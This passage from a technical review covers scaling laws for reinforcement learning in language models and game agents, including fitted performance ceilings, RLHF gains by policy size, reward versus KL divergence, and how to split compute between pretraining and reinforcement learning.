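Several fitted ceilings were implausible or unstable. For the same run on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the fitted ceiling was exactly 100%, the highest value the method allowed. The ceiling was also 100% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, where the policy scored only 35% at step 200. The estimated C_mid there was about 20,000 steps, but the run lasted only 350. For the run with added code, the LiveCodeBench ceiling was 48.5% when the team measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in steps. The policy scored 36.7% at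 step 200, so the first estimate leaves about 12 points to gain and the second about 1.

These fits covered far fewer steps than those of Khatri and colleagues and kept the earliest measurements, so they don't show that the sigmoid fails when used as intended. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also derived both formulas from a simplified model of training, where reinforcement learning changes how often the policy picks each reasoning strategy. The derivation guarantees a close match only over a limited range of compute, and the team advises checking longer forecasts separately.

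By contrast, the fits were quite stable in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), which fits the sigmoid to the cumulative share of problems solved and measures compute by the number of model generations. Removing the last 30% of the data lowered the fitted ceiling by 1.6%, and dropping half of the points at random gave a standard deviation of 1.1%. The extrapolation was modest, since the full run was only about 1.4 times as long as the shortened one. The researchers consider the fits a useful additional measure but no substitute for real long runs.

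*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated ceilings only for models with 20 million parameters, because no larger model came close enough to levelling off within the compute budget. Estimates for larger models would have needed about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute per run. Across the ten small models, the ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and were higher for models with a lower pretraining loss. A linear fit on pretraining loss accounted for 90% of the variation. A ceiling measured on one starting model is therefore a poor guide to the ceiling of another that had more or better pretraining, even with the same recipe.

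Large developers have published curves that show no ceiling. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes log-linear growth in pass rates on the training data with the number of steps, and smooth gains on held-out tasks. Microsoft AI's report on MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) describes "sustained log-linear climbs" over many thousands of steps. Both are developers' accounts of their own models. They are also compatible with the sigmoid, which is nearly straight in its middle section when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, any such line must eventually bend, though these hadn't yet.

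### Scores on outside benchmarks

A forecast for held-out training problems can be accurate even when the policy has stopped improving on other tasks. Khatri and colleagues saw this in their runs with smaller batches, where scores on outside benchmarks levelled off early while the pass rate on held-out problems kept rising. The fitted curve did not show this because it used only the held-out problems.

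Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted the curves directly to scores on outside benchmarks. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics, the main training subject, and less so for coding and planning. The average over five benchmarks was smoother and easier to forecast than most of the individual scores, so a forecast can be accurate for an average but poor for the individual scores in it.

Training on mathematics lowered some scores on other tasks. After 200 steps, the Qwen3 policy had improved from 75.5% to 87.4% on MATH500, but it had dropped from 66.2% to 59.6% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and from 30.9% to 22.7% on a tool-use benchmark. A Gemma 3 model trained on the same problems improved on the tool-use benchmark, from 43.3% to 52.6%. The direction of the change depended on the starting model, so a developer can't safely predict it from a run on a different model. Forecasting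 several abilities requires a separate curve for each, measured on the intended model.

### Forecasts for game-playing agents

Pass rates have a natural limit and average over many problems, which helps make them smooth. Rewards in other kinds of reinforcement learning often lack these properties. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) looked for predictable curves in two video games whose levels change from one play to the next, the space shooter Starpilot and the survival game Craftax. They trained small neural networks from scratch, so their results apply only indirectly to language models.

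The usual measure of an agent in reinforcement learning is its average return, the total reward it collects in a game. Because designers choose the rewards by hand, return can jump when an agent discovers a well-rewarded skill and stay flat while the agent makes progress that earns little. In 2023, Jacob Hilton, Jie Tang and John Schulman proposed replacing return with intrinsic performance, the smallest amount of training compute that can produce an equally good agent. If reaching a given return takes at least $10^{15}$ FLOP, every agent with that return has an intrinsic performance of $10^{15}$ FLOP. This gives a smooth scale for deciding how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. However, as Zheng and colleagues point out, it can't forecast how good an agent will be, because it expresses quality in units of compute.

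They used Elo scores instead. Every agent played the same 1,024 reserved levels, and for each pair of agents, the one with the higher return on a level won that level. They converted the win rates into Elo scores and set the score of an agent that moves at random to zero. Only the order of the returns on each level matters, so a sudden jump in reward has less effect.

Elo rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase added about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, enough for the better-trained agent to win on roughly 80% of levels. The team fitted the line to budgets between $10^{15}$ and $10^{17}$ FLOP and tested it on larger ones:

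| Game and budget | Forecast Elo | Actual Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Starpilot, $10^{18}$ FLOP | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| Starpilot, $10^{19}$ FLOP | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax, $10^{18}$ FLOP | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax, $10^{19}$ FLOP | 2,267 | 2,186 |

At 100 times the largest fitted budget, both forecasts were about 80 points too high. An agent as strong as forecast would have beaten the actual one on 61% of levels, where an accurate forecast would give 50%. The forecasts are still useful at that distance, but the overestimates in both games may mean that progress was starting to slow. The same kind of line fitted to average return extrapolated much worse in Starpilot and didn't fit even the original data well in Craftax.

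The team also forecast good settings for larger runs. The best batch size grew about 2.5-fold in Starpilot and 1.8-fold in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute. This agrees with the language-model result that larger batches help when more compute is available. The forecast model size was 31% too large in Starpilot and 3% too large in Craftax at $10^{18}$ FLOP, but neither error changed the result much. With the forecast settings, the $10^{19}$ FLOP run in Craftax scored 54.0%, compared with 20.6% for the best previous published result, though the new run used over 30 times as much game experience.

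A drawback of Elo for planning is that it only ranks agents within a group. Unlike a pass rate, it does not show whether an agent can do a particular task, so a developer who needs a model to solve a certain share of problems would still have to forecast the pass rate.

The Craftax results also don't fit a single smooth law. A larger network did better than a smaller one at $10^{14}$ FLOP, worse at $3 \times 10^{14}$ and better again at $10^{15}$. The team suspects that the agents were replacing one skill with another. They first learned to fight enemies, which was easier, and then learned to enter the dungeon. The first dungeon door is open from the start, so they stopped fighting even though it still earned rewards. This exchange doesn't need a larger network, and the smaller network could learn from more experience for the same compute. Success rates for the two skills during training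 support this explanation, but the team didn't test it directly.

Zheng and colleagues link the pattern to ray interference, in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another. Whether this occurs depends on the game's rules and the training algorithm, so they doubt that one scaling law could hold for every environment. They tested only one algorithm, and another might not show the same reversal.

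## Choosing the policy size when people judge the answers

No program can reliably check whether a summary or a chat reply is good, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer. Between 2020 and 2022, three projects at OpenAI and Anthropic tested RLHF this way on policies of several sizes. Their results are good evidence that a larger policy gives better answers, but much weaker evidence that it gains more from RLHF.

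### Final quality and gain over the baseline

Final quality is how often people prefer the trained policy's answers to those of a fixed opponent. The gain is how often they prefer the trained policy's answers to those of its own SFT baseline. Developers need to know the final quality to choose a model to release, and the gain to decide whether reinforcement learning is worth its compute at a given size.

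As models grow, a policy's win rate against its own SFT baseline can fall even though people prefer its answers to those of smaller policies. Suppose a small SFT baseline has an Elo score of 0 and reinforcement learning raises it to 200, while a large baseline starts at 250 and rises to 350. The small policy then wins 76% of comparisons with its own baseline and the large one only 64%, but the large policy beats the small one in 70% of comparisons. Even the large SFT baseline would beat the small policy in 57%.

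Published win rates often measure final quality, because researchers compare every policy with the same opponent. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compares its policies with summaries written by people. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT policies of every size with the 175B SFT model, because its performance was near the middle of the range. To calculate the policy's gain over its baseline at each size, a reader has to convert both win rates to Elo and subtract.

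Subtracting Elo scores measured against a shared baseline only approximates how two policies would compare directly. InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons against the 175B SFT model, while a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on FLAN, a collection of public language tasks, won 29.8% against the same model. The resulting Elo difference of 325 points implies that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, but it won 78% when labelers compared the two directly. Comparing each policy with its own baseline avoids this error.

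Gains also depend on the judges, the prompts and the treatment of ties. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), human judges put a 7B policy 364 Elo points above its starting model for helpfulness, while GPT-4 put it 245 points above. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), people preferred a 7B policy to its SFT baseline by 62% to 5% on a harmlessness test, but only by 44% to 30% on a helpfulness test. Counting undecided comparisons as half a win each gives gains of 225 and 49 Elo points, while excluding them gives 437 and 67. Gains vary so much at a single model size that it is unsafe to infer the effect of size by comparing separate papers.

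### Larger policies and better answers

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) baselines learned from summaries written by the original posters. The reward model, critic and policy were the same size in each run, and each policy wrote a million summaries during PPO. Labelers preferred the 1.3B policy's summaries to the posters' in 61% of comparisons. They preferred those of a 13B model trained only with SFT in 43%, so reinforcement learning helped more than a tenfold increase in parameters did.

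The 6.7B policy did better still, at about 70%. The policies had learned to write longer summaries, which labelers tended to prefer, and correcting for length lowered the figure to about 65%. Labelers gave 45% of the 6.7B policy's summaries the top score for overall quality on a seven-point scale, compared with 20% for its SFT baseline.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters, all with a 6B reward model. Labelers preferred the 1.3B policy's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. This comparison overstates the benefit of reinforcement learning, because GPT-3 had no fine-tuning, while the 1.3B policy had first been trained on human-written answers. The baseline also mattered at 175B, where labelers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt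 that steered it towards following instructions.

Parameter counts are a poor guide to quality across different model families. *SLiC-HF* (2023) compares a 770-million-parameter policy, based on Google's T5, with the 6.7B summariser from Stiennon and colleagues. The small policy learned from an 11B model that ranked its summaries, without policy-gradient reinforcement learning. People preferred its summaries 66% of the time, though the two policies were about equal after a correction for length. The small model's SFT baseline had already matched the 6.7B SFT baseline, so the small policy started with no disadvantage.

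### How the gain changed with size

Stiennon and colleagues also tested their Reddit-trained models on news articles, without training them on news. Labelers scored the summaries from 1 to 7, and these results allow a comparison of gains at two sizes:

| Model | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with examples in the prompt | 4.11 | 4.60 |
| SFT baseline | 4.26 | 4.41 |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.86 | 5.25 |
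| Gain over the SFT baseline | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Gain over the pretrained model | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The larger policy gained more over its SFT baseline than the smaller one did. Some of this gain came from length, since the larger policy's summaries were 48 characters longer than its baseline's, compared with 28 for the smaller policy. After subtracting Stiennon and colleagues' estimate of the effect of length on each policy's score, the gains are about 0.4 points at 6.7B and 0.2 at 1.3B. The larger policy also had a larger reward model, which matched labelers' choices more often on news summaries.

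The smaller policy gained more than the larger one when measured from the pretrained model. Supervised fine-tuning on Reddit posts had left the 6.7B model worse at summarising news than the pretrained version with examples in its prompt. Part of the gain from reinforcement learning at 6.7B may therefore have been recovery from that loss.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used seven model sizes in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. They trained each starting model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless replies, rather than first fine-tuning it on human-written answers. Crowdworkers then chatted with two models at once and chose the better reply at each turn.

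Training raised Elo scores by about the same amount at every policy size. Small policies might have gained more than large ones if the preference data had come from models of every size. Almost all of it came from conversations with 52B models, so the reward models were trained on few answers like those of a small policy.

Studies since 2024 address the question less directly. Hou and colleagues found that gains shrank between 9B and 200B parameters, but they measured this on reasoning benchmarks rather than in human comparisons. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a "positive scaling trend" with model size because its improved recipe also beat the baseline recipe on a large model. That result compares two recipes, not a policy with its SFT baseline. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) has a more suitable design, with PPO run from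 the SFT baselines of Pythia models with 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters, but it measures trustworthiness rather than preference. It is therefore uncertain whether the constant gain seen at Anthropic would hold for current chat models.

### Benchmark scores in small and large policies

Training with human feedback can make a policy more popular with users but worse at other tasks, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Bai and colleagues measured it on tests that included MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing the sensible end to a story) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). Without examples in the prompt, average accuracy fell in the small policies and rose in the 13B and 52B ones. With a few examples, those two scored about the same as before training. They put the dividing line at around 10 billion parameters.

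The pattern was the same for programming. The team applied its usual training, which included almost no code, to models already trained on Python code. Scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell for small policies and rose modestly for large ones. With a suitable prompt, the original 52B code model did slightly better than the version that had gone through this training. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the large policies improved, and the improvement grew with size.

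The experiment may exaggerate the difference between small and large policies for two reasons. The preference data came from 52B models, so it suited the large policies better. The multiple-choice tests also listed the options in the prompt, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones.

A large policy can still lose accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues saw scores fall below GPT-3's on several tests, including HellaSwag, where Anthropic's largest policies had improved. Mixing ordinary pretraining updates into PPO greatly reduced these drops, and labelers liked the answers about as much as before. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports that some PPO policies also did much worse than their SFT baseline on a broad set of language tasks, and that rewards tailored to the type of request reduced the drop.

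The 10-billion-parameter mark probably reflects how capable models of that size were in 2022, so it shouldn't serve as a fixed threshold. The 9B policies that Hou and colleagues trained two years later lost little on MMLU and improved on average. Tests on small models alone can still mislead a developer about large ones, as Bai and colleagues warned.

### Reward and the square root of KL divergence

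Bai and colleagues also found that, for much of training, the reward-model score rose nearly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. When they used the same 52B reward model to train and score policies of different sizes, the lines were roughly parallel. These patterns may help to forecast the result of a large run.

For a small change to the policy, the KL divergence from the starting policy grows with the square of the change, because it is zero at the start and can't be negative. The reward grows in direct proportion to the change, because the starting model wasn't trained on that reward and is unlikely to be at a maximum. The reward gain is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence.

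The slope can be worked out for an ideal update. For a given divergence, the largest possible gain comes from multiplying the probability of each answer y by $e^{\lambda r(y)}$, where r is its reward, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. If σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the starting model's answers to a prompt, a small λ raises the average reward by about λσ² and the divergence by about λ²σ²/2. Eliminating λ gives

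$$\Delta r \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

With σ = 0.5, a divergence of 2 allows a gain of at most 1 point of reward, which corresponds to 174 Elo points if the reward model is accurate. Doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. Actual training falls short of this limit. Stiennon and colleagues found that PPO policies diverged further from the SFT baseline than best-of-n selection did at the same average reward.

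Under this formula, parallel lines would mean that the starting models' answers had about the same spread in reward at every model size. Bai and colleagues suggest saving compute by training a small policy and measuring only the starting score of a large one. If the small policy's score rises from −1 to 1 and the large model starts at 0, the large policy's forecast score at the same divergence is 2.

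They present this as a conjecture. The line relates reward to divergence, not to compute, so it can't show how many training steps the large policy would need. Reward also stops tracking quality. The team trained two reward models on separate halves of the preference data, then used one to train the policy and the other to check it. Their scores matched up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. In a separate test, crowdworkers' Elo ratings didn't match the reward model's predictions. Small policies were also harder to keep stable, which makes their slopes less reliable.

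### Why gains shrink or grow

One explanation for shrinking gains is that a better starting model has less room to improve. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) makes this precise for a simple case, in which a model learns to imitate whichever of its own answers people prefer. Let h(y) be the probability that a rater prefers answer y to another answer drawn at random from the same model. Its average is always one half. After training with unlimited data, the model gives answer y with 2h(y) times the original probability, so its win rate against the original model is

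$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(h)$$

If raters find all the answers equally good, the variance is zero and the win rate stays at 50%. If they can rank a large variety of answers perfectly, h is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance is 1/12 and the win rate is 67%. Reinforcement learning can exceed 67% because it repeats the process many times. The formula still shows that the room for improvement depends on how much the model's current answers differ in quality, not on how far they are from perfect. A large model may answer easy prompts so consistently that it can learn nothing from them, and harder prompts could restore the gain.

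Raters who can't tell good answers apart have the same effect. If people truly prefer the trained policy 80% of the time but choose at random in 30% of comparisons, the measured win rate is 71%, and a gain of 241 Elo points looks like 156. Stiennon and colleagues found signs of this after reinforcement learning. Two labelers agreed 70.8% of the time when both summaries came from the 6.7B SFT baseline, but only about 60% (±6 points) when both came from the 6.7B policy. Agreement on the 1.3B SFT baseline was 68.6%, so at these small sizes a larger model didn't make judging harder. Size could matter more for much larger models, whose mistakes are harder to spot.

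A reward model much smaller than the policy could also limit the gain. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6B reward model partly because training a 175B one could be unstable. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that the larger reward models had a lower validation loss. The 175B policy still clearly beat its SFT baseline, so a large gain is possible with a reward model about 29 times smaller than the policy, though the small reward model may have prevented a larger gain.

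How much a model has already learned from the SFT data is probably the hardest factor to separate from size. Anthropic's starting models had learned only to imitate the effect of a prompt, so much of the improvement had to come from reinforcement learning at every size. A model that has learned from many excellent answers has less left to gain, and a larger model may learn more from the same examples. This matters enough that, in the news results from Stiennon and colleagues' study, the order of the two policies' gains reversed when the baseline changed. A developer comparing sizes should therefore use the same SFT data for each and also measure the gain over the pretrained model.

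### Running the comparison

For most developers, final quality should decide the policy size, within their training and serving budgets. When inference compute is scarce, a smaller policy trained with reinforcement learning is a serious alternative, since the 1.3B summariser outperformed a supervised model ten times its size. To choose between sizes, developers can compare the trained policies blind on prompts from the intended users, and compare each policy with its own baseline.

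These tests need many judgments. With 1,000 independent comparisons, a measured win rate of 64% has a 95% confidence interval of about 3 percentage points either way, or about 22 Elo points. The difference between two gains measured this way has an interval of about 32 points either way. If the larger policy appears to gain 20 points less than the smaller one, that isn't enough to conclude that the gain shrinks with size.

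## Choosing the policy size when answers are checked automatically

When a program checks the answers, developers can compare policies of different sizes by pass rate, without human judges. Tan and colleagues did this in a September 2025 study, revised in April 2026, of 63 fine-tuned models with up to 72 billion parameters. They fitted a formula that links policy size, compute and pass rate. Under this formula, larger policies generally do better, but the advantage shrinks as policies grow, and with little compute a 32B policy can beat a 72B one.

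### The experiment

The team used the seven sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family with one architecture, from 0.5B to 72B. At each size they trained both the base model, which has only been pretrained, and the instruct model, which can already follow instructions. They trained each configuration three times, using GRPO on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The problems ranged from easy to hard, judged by how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved them. The team then repeated the experiment with four Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B.

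The measure is the test loss L, the share of 500 held-out problems that the policy gets wrong, or one minus the pass rate.

### A power law with a slope that levels off

The formula has two parts:

$$\log L(N, X) = -k(N)\,\log X + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

N is the number of parameters, and X is either the training compute or the number of training problems. E(N) sets the level of the curve, and k(N), the learning efficiency, sets its slope. Multiplying the compute by a given factor always removes the same proportion of the remaining errors. With k = 0.1, ten times the compute multiplies L by 10^(−0.1) ≈ 0.79, removing 21% of the errors.

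K_max is the efficiency that an infinitely large policy would have, and N_0 is the size at which a policy has half that efficiency. If N_0 were 4B, a 32B policy would have 89% of the maximum and a 72B policy 95%, so more than doubling the size would raise the efficiency by only about 7%.

The fitted values of N_0 are much larger, so the benefit of size fades more slowly. They range from 11.5B to 28.3B for Qwen2.5 and from 8.5B to 12.7B for Llama 3, depending on the type of model and the fitting method. One fit for the Qwen2.5 base models gives K_max = 0.135 and N_0 = 13.1B. The table applies that fit and adds the pass rates that the team measured after training:

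| Policy size | Share of K_max | Errors removed by 10 times the compute | Pass rate, base | Pass rate, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 4% | 1% | 7.0% | 7.8% |
| 3B | 19% | 6% | 18.2% | 21.6% |
| 7B | 35% | 10% | 33.8% | 38.0% |
| 14B | 52% | 15% | 45.0% | 48.8% |
| 32B | 71% | 20% | 54.0% | 59.0% |
| 72B | 85% | 23% | 60.7% | 61.7% |

The slope doubles between 7B and 32B and rises by another 19% between 32B and 72B. Even at 72B, halving the errors would take about 430 times the compute.

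### Forecasting the 72B policy

The team fitted the formula to the models of up to 32B, and its forecast of the 72B policy's efficiency closely matched the actual runs. The forecast gives only the slope of the larger policy's curve. The law includes no formula for E(N), so a developer still has to measure the curve's level before predicting the policy's pass rate.

The individual parameters are less certain than the slope. For the instruct models, fitting the smaller sizes gives N_0 = 28.3B and fitting the early part of training gives 17.3B, but both fits imply a slope of about 0.103 at 72B. At 400B the two fits would differ by about 10%, and the data can't show which is right.

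All the fits have an R² above 0.99, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the team reports one R² for all sizes together. Most of the variation in L is between sizes, from about 0.94 for the smallest policy to 0.43 for the largest. A formula with a separate level for each size would probably have a high R² even if its slopes were somewhat wrong.

The curve had the same form for Llama 3 as for Qwen2.5, but K_max was only 0.074 to 0.091, compared with 0.128 to 0.163 for Qwen2.5. A developer can therefore reuse the formula but not its constants. The team concludes from the Llama 3 runs that the law doesn't depend on the architecture, but they tested no Llama 3 model between 8B and 70B, where most of the levelling off should occur.

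### When the smaller policy wins

At equal compute, the 32B policy led the 72B policy at first and then fell behind. A 72B policy uses 2.25 times as much compute per token, so the same budget lets it train on fewer than half as many problems. With the fitted slope of 0.114, that gives it about 10% more errors than if it had trained on as many problems as the 32B policy. It leads at equal compute only if its advantage at equal data is larger than that. When the number of problems was the limit instead of compute, the largest policy did best throughout.

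The budget at which the larger policy takes the lead is hard to predict because the two curves are nearly parallel. Their slopes differ by about 0.018 in the fit above. The 72B base policy's pass rate has a standard error of 0.8 points across the three runs, and shifting one curve up or down by that much moves the crossing point by a factor of almost three. A developer with a budget near the crossing should compare short runs at both sizes rather than rely on the formula.

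The crossing also depends on how each run divides its compute. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, compared 1.5B, 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 policies at equal FLOP. They counted the compute for sampling, updating and scoring separately, and trained with LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices and keeps the original weights fixed. With automatic checks, the 3B runs with the highest training reward spent about 72% of their compute on updates. With a process reward model, the figure was about 45%, partly because the reward model used some of the compute. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that developers have to choose the size and the division together. Their evidence for any particular choice is weak, since the best runs for each reward scored between 69.8% and 71.4% on 500 test problems, a difference well within the noise.

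### The power law and the sigmoid

The sigmoid that Khatri and colleagues fitted to their training curves looks very different from this law, but the two are closely related. Rearranging the sigmoid gives the gap between the pass rate R and the ceiling A:

$$A - R(C) = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C/C_{\text{mid}})^B} \approx (A - R_0)\left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^{-B} \quad \text{for } C \gg C_{\text{mid}}$$

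Late in training, the gap between the sigmoid and A therefore also shrinks as a power law. In Tan and colleagues' law, the gap to a perfect score shrinks this way, so only the sigmoid allows a policy to level off before it solves every problem.

A sigmoid's slope isn't constant on a log-log plot of failure rate against compute. For a pass-rate curve that starts at 0.25 and approaches 0.61 with B = 2, the slope k is 0.32 at C_mid, 0.10 at four times C_mid and 0.03 at eight times. A short run may be unable to distinguish this from a straight line, but the forecasts soon diverge. If the line stayed straight with a slope of 0.114, a 72B policy with a pass rate of 60% would reach 69% with ten times the compute and 76% with a hundred times. A sigmoid with a ceiling of 0.65 would stay below both.

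Khatri and colleagues' 7,400-step run levelled off near 0.65, which suggests a ceiling. Tan and colleagues trained for only about 100 steps, making one pass through 50,000 problems in batches of 512.

Their own appendix contains an alternative with a ceiling:

$$L = L_{\min} + S(N) + \frac{\Delta(N)}{1 + (D/D_{\text{half}})^{B}}$$

L_min is the loss that would remain at any size and with any amount of data. S(N), the extra loss due to limited size, falls as a power of N. Δ(N) is the largest reduction in loss that training can produce. D is the number of training problems, and D_half is the number at which the policy has achieved half of that reduction. D_half differs between sizes. B sets the steepness, as in the sigmoid. When fitted to the first 30% of training, this formula predicted the rest well for base models from 3B to 72B. The simpler law approximates the steepest section of this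 curve. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a ceiling, and a developer planning a much longer run should assume there is one.

### One learning rate and 500 test problems

Every policy used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 512. If a 72B policy learns best at a different rate from a 7B one, k(N) depends on the training settings as well as on size. Poor tuning could then explain part of the levelling off beyond 32B.

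Zheng and colleagues' results from video games are somewhat reassuring about the learning rate. Across the model sizes they tried, the best learning rate fell by only about 5% in one game and 17% in the other for each tenfold increase in compute. But the best batch size grew substantially, so the fixed batch size may be the larger problem. Results from games are only weak evidence about language models, and a short sweep of learning rates at 7B and 72B would answer the question more directly.

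The order of the problems could also affect the shape of the curves. The problems became harder during training, so the first 30% of a run used the easiest 30% of the problems. Each curve therefore combines the effect of more training with the effect of harder problems.

The test set is small too. A pass rate of 60% on 500 problems has a 95% confidence interval of about 4 points either way, and three repeated runs don't reduce this because they use the same problems. Comparisons between sizes are more accurate, since every policy answers the same questions, but the trained 32B and 72B instruct policies are only 2.7 points apart. Khatri and colleagues' test has twice as many problems and 16 answers to each, so its results vary much less.

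The test conditions also seem to affect the scores. On the same 500 problems, Qwen3's 4B model scored 41.8% and its 32B model 41.2%, but the smaller model is unlikely to be more capable. One possible cause is the experiment's limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, which may have cut off the newer models' longer reasoning. The team's claim that its 32B and 72B policies match or surpass Qwen3 models of similar size therefore needs to be tested with a higher token limit.

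### Repeated problems and extra samples

A developer with few training problems can reuse each one many times. The team fixed the total number of problems seen in training and drew them from smaller and smaller subsets. Repeating a subset up to 25 times did no significant harm, but at 100 repeats the policy overfitted. With a total of 50,000, for example, 2,000 different problems would be enough and 500 would be too few. Repetition probably does less damage here than in pretraining because the policy writes new answers each time instead of training on the same text again.

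The team also varied the number of samples per prompt for the 7B policies, from 4 to 32. For the same number of problems, 32 samples gave the lowest loss. For the same compute, fewer samples worked better at small budgets and more samples worked better at large ones, which agrees with the *IsoCompute Playbook* by Cheng and colleagues.

### Transfer beyond mathematics

Training on mathematics improved results on other mathematics problems. Test loss fell modestly but steadily on GSM8K, MATH500 and two competition sets, though the competition sets have only 30 and 40 problems. Scores hardly changed on HumanEval, a programming test, or on SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level subjects. On zebra puzzles, where the solver works out a table of facts from clues, larger policies got worse, most clearly at 14B.

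A larger policy therefore doesn't by itself make the training carry over to other tasks. Adding examples of the target task to the training data is more promising. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to 48,000 mathematics problems, coding scores improved, but not all other subjects benefited.

### Splitting a budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning

Tan and colleagues' budgets exclude the compute used to produce the starting models. A developer who also pretrains the model has to decide how much compute to reserve for reinforcement learning.

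*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* examines this choice with chess, because pretraining ordinary language models dozens of times would take too much compute. The researchers pretrained models on records of human games, fine-tuned them to imitate written-out lines of play, and then trained them on puzzles with GRPO. The reward was 1 only if every move was correct. For four model sizes between 20 and 680 million parameters, they stopped pretraining at different points and used the rest of the compute budget for reinforcement learning.

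At small budgets, almost everything should go to pretraining, and the best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget. For the 20-million-parameter model it rose from 5% to 32%. To compare sizes, the researchers fitted a joint formula:

$$R = f(L_{\text{pt}}) + g(N, T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

L_pt is the pretraining loss, T the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL the compute for reinforcement learning and C_ref a fixed reference amount. The first term is the pass rate at C_ref, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. When the model size can also change, the formula gives a best share of about 20% for budgets that suit a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for those that suit a 680-million-parameter model. The best balance between parameters and pretraining tokens stayed close to the usual pretraining rule even with reinforcement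 learning included.

The slope g depended mainly on the number of pretraining tokens and only weakly on model size. This complicates the result of Tan and colleagues, who treat parameter count as the only difference between the Qwen2.5 models. A larger model usually also reaches a lower pretraining loss, so k(N) probably reflects both parameter count and pretraining loss.

The best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning depends on how people will use the model. With 16 attempts per puzzle, extra pretraining often raised the share of puzzles solved more than reinforcement learning did. A developer who plans to generate many answers and check them should therefore put more compute into pretraining.

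A simplified mathematical model also implies that pretraining should get the most compute, but its results differ for large budgets. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) represents all three stages with single-layer networks. Pretraining finds useful features in the data, supervised fine-tuning corrects every step of a task using labels that are sometimes wrong, and reinforcement learning gives a reward only when all the steps are right. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a good starting point. On a six-step task, a policy that gets each step right 60% of the time earns a reward in 5% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time earns a reward in 53%.

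In this model, the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls, partly because longer supervised fine-tuning also improves the final result of reinforcement learning. Noisier labels raise this share. The model freezes the pretrained features and ignores the cost of obtaining labels, so its percentages don't apply to real systems.

The chess formula can't show such a fall caused by saturation, because it assumes that reinforcement learning gains never level off. If they do, the formula will assign too much of a large budget to reinforcement learning. The rising share is therefore more convincing within the range of the chess runs than beyond it. The researchers also pretrained a 1B language model on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text and found that longer pretraining led to higher scores and faster improvement under reinforcement learning.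 That supports the formula's structure, but they didn't test different splits of one budget with the language model.

Any such split also depends on how compute is counted. Tan and colleagues count 6 FLOP per parameter per token, for one forward and one backward pass. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses 8, because the policy must also generate the answer, and 10 when a reference model processes the answer for the KL term. Tan and colleagues used a KL penalty, so by that count their runs took about two thirds more compute than they report. The difference doesn't change the ranking of sizes, but it matters when a developer compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. The chess study also measures compute in FLOP, so a developer who pays for GPU-hours would need to recalculate the split in those units.

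### Why size helped here but not under a learned reward

Hou and colleagues found that gains shrank between 9B and 200B when a reward model scored the answers. Part of the contrast with automatically checked answers comes from how researchers measure gains. Under the alternative formula, which has a ceiling, training could add at most 7 points to the pass rate at 3B, 19 at 7B, 33 at 32B and 31 at 72B. The gain in points had stopped growing by 72B, although the larger policy still removed a greater proportion of its errors for each increase in compute.

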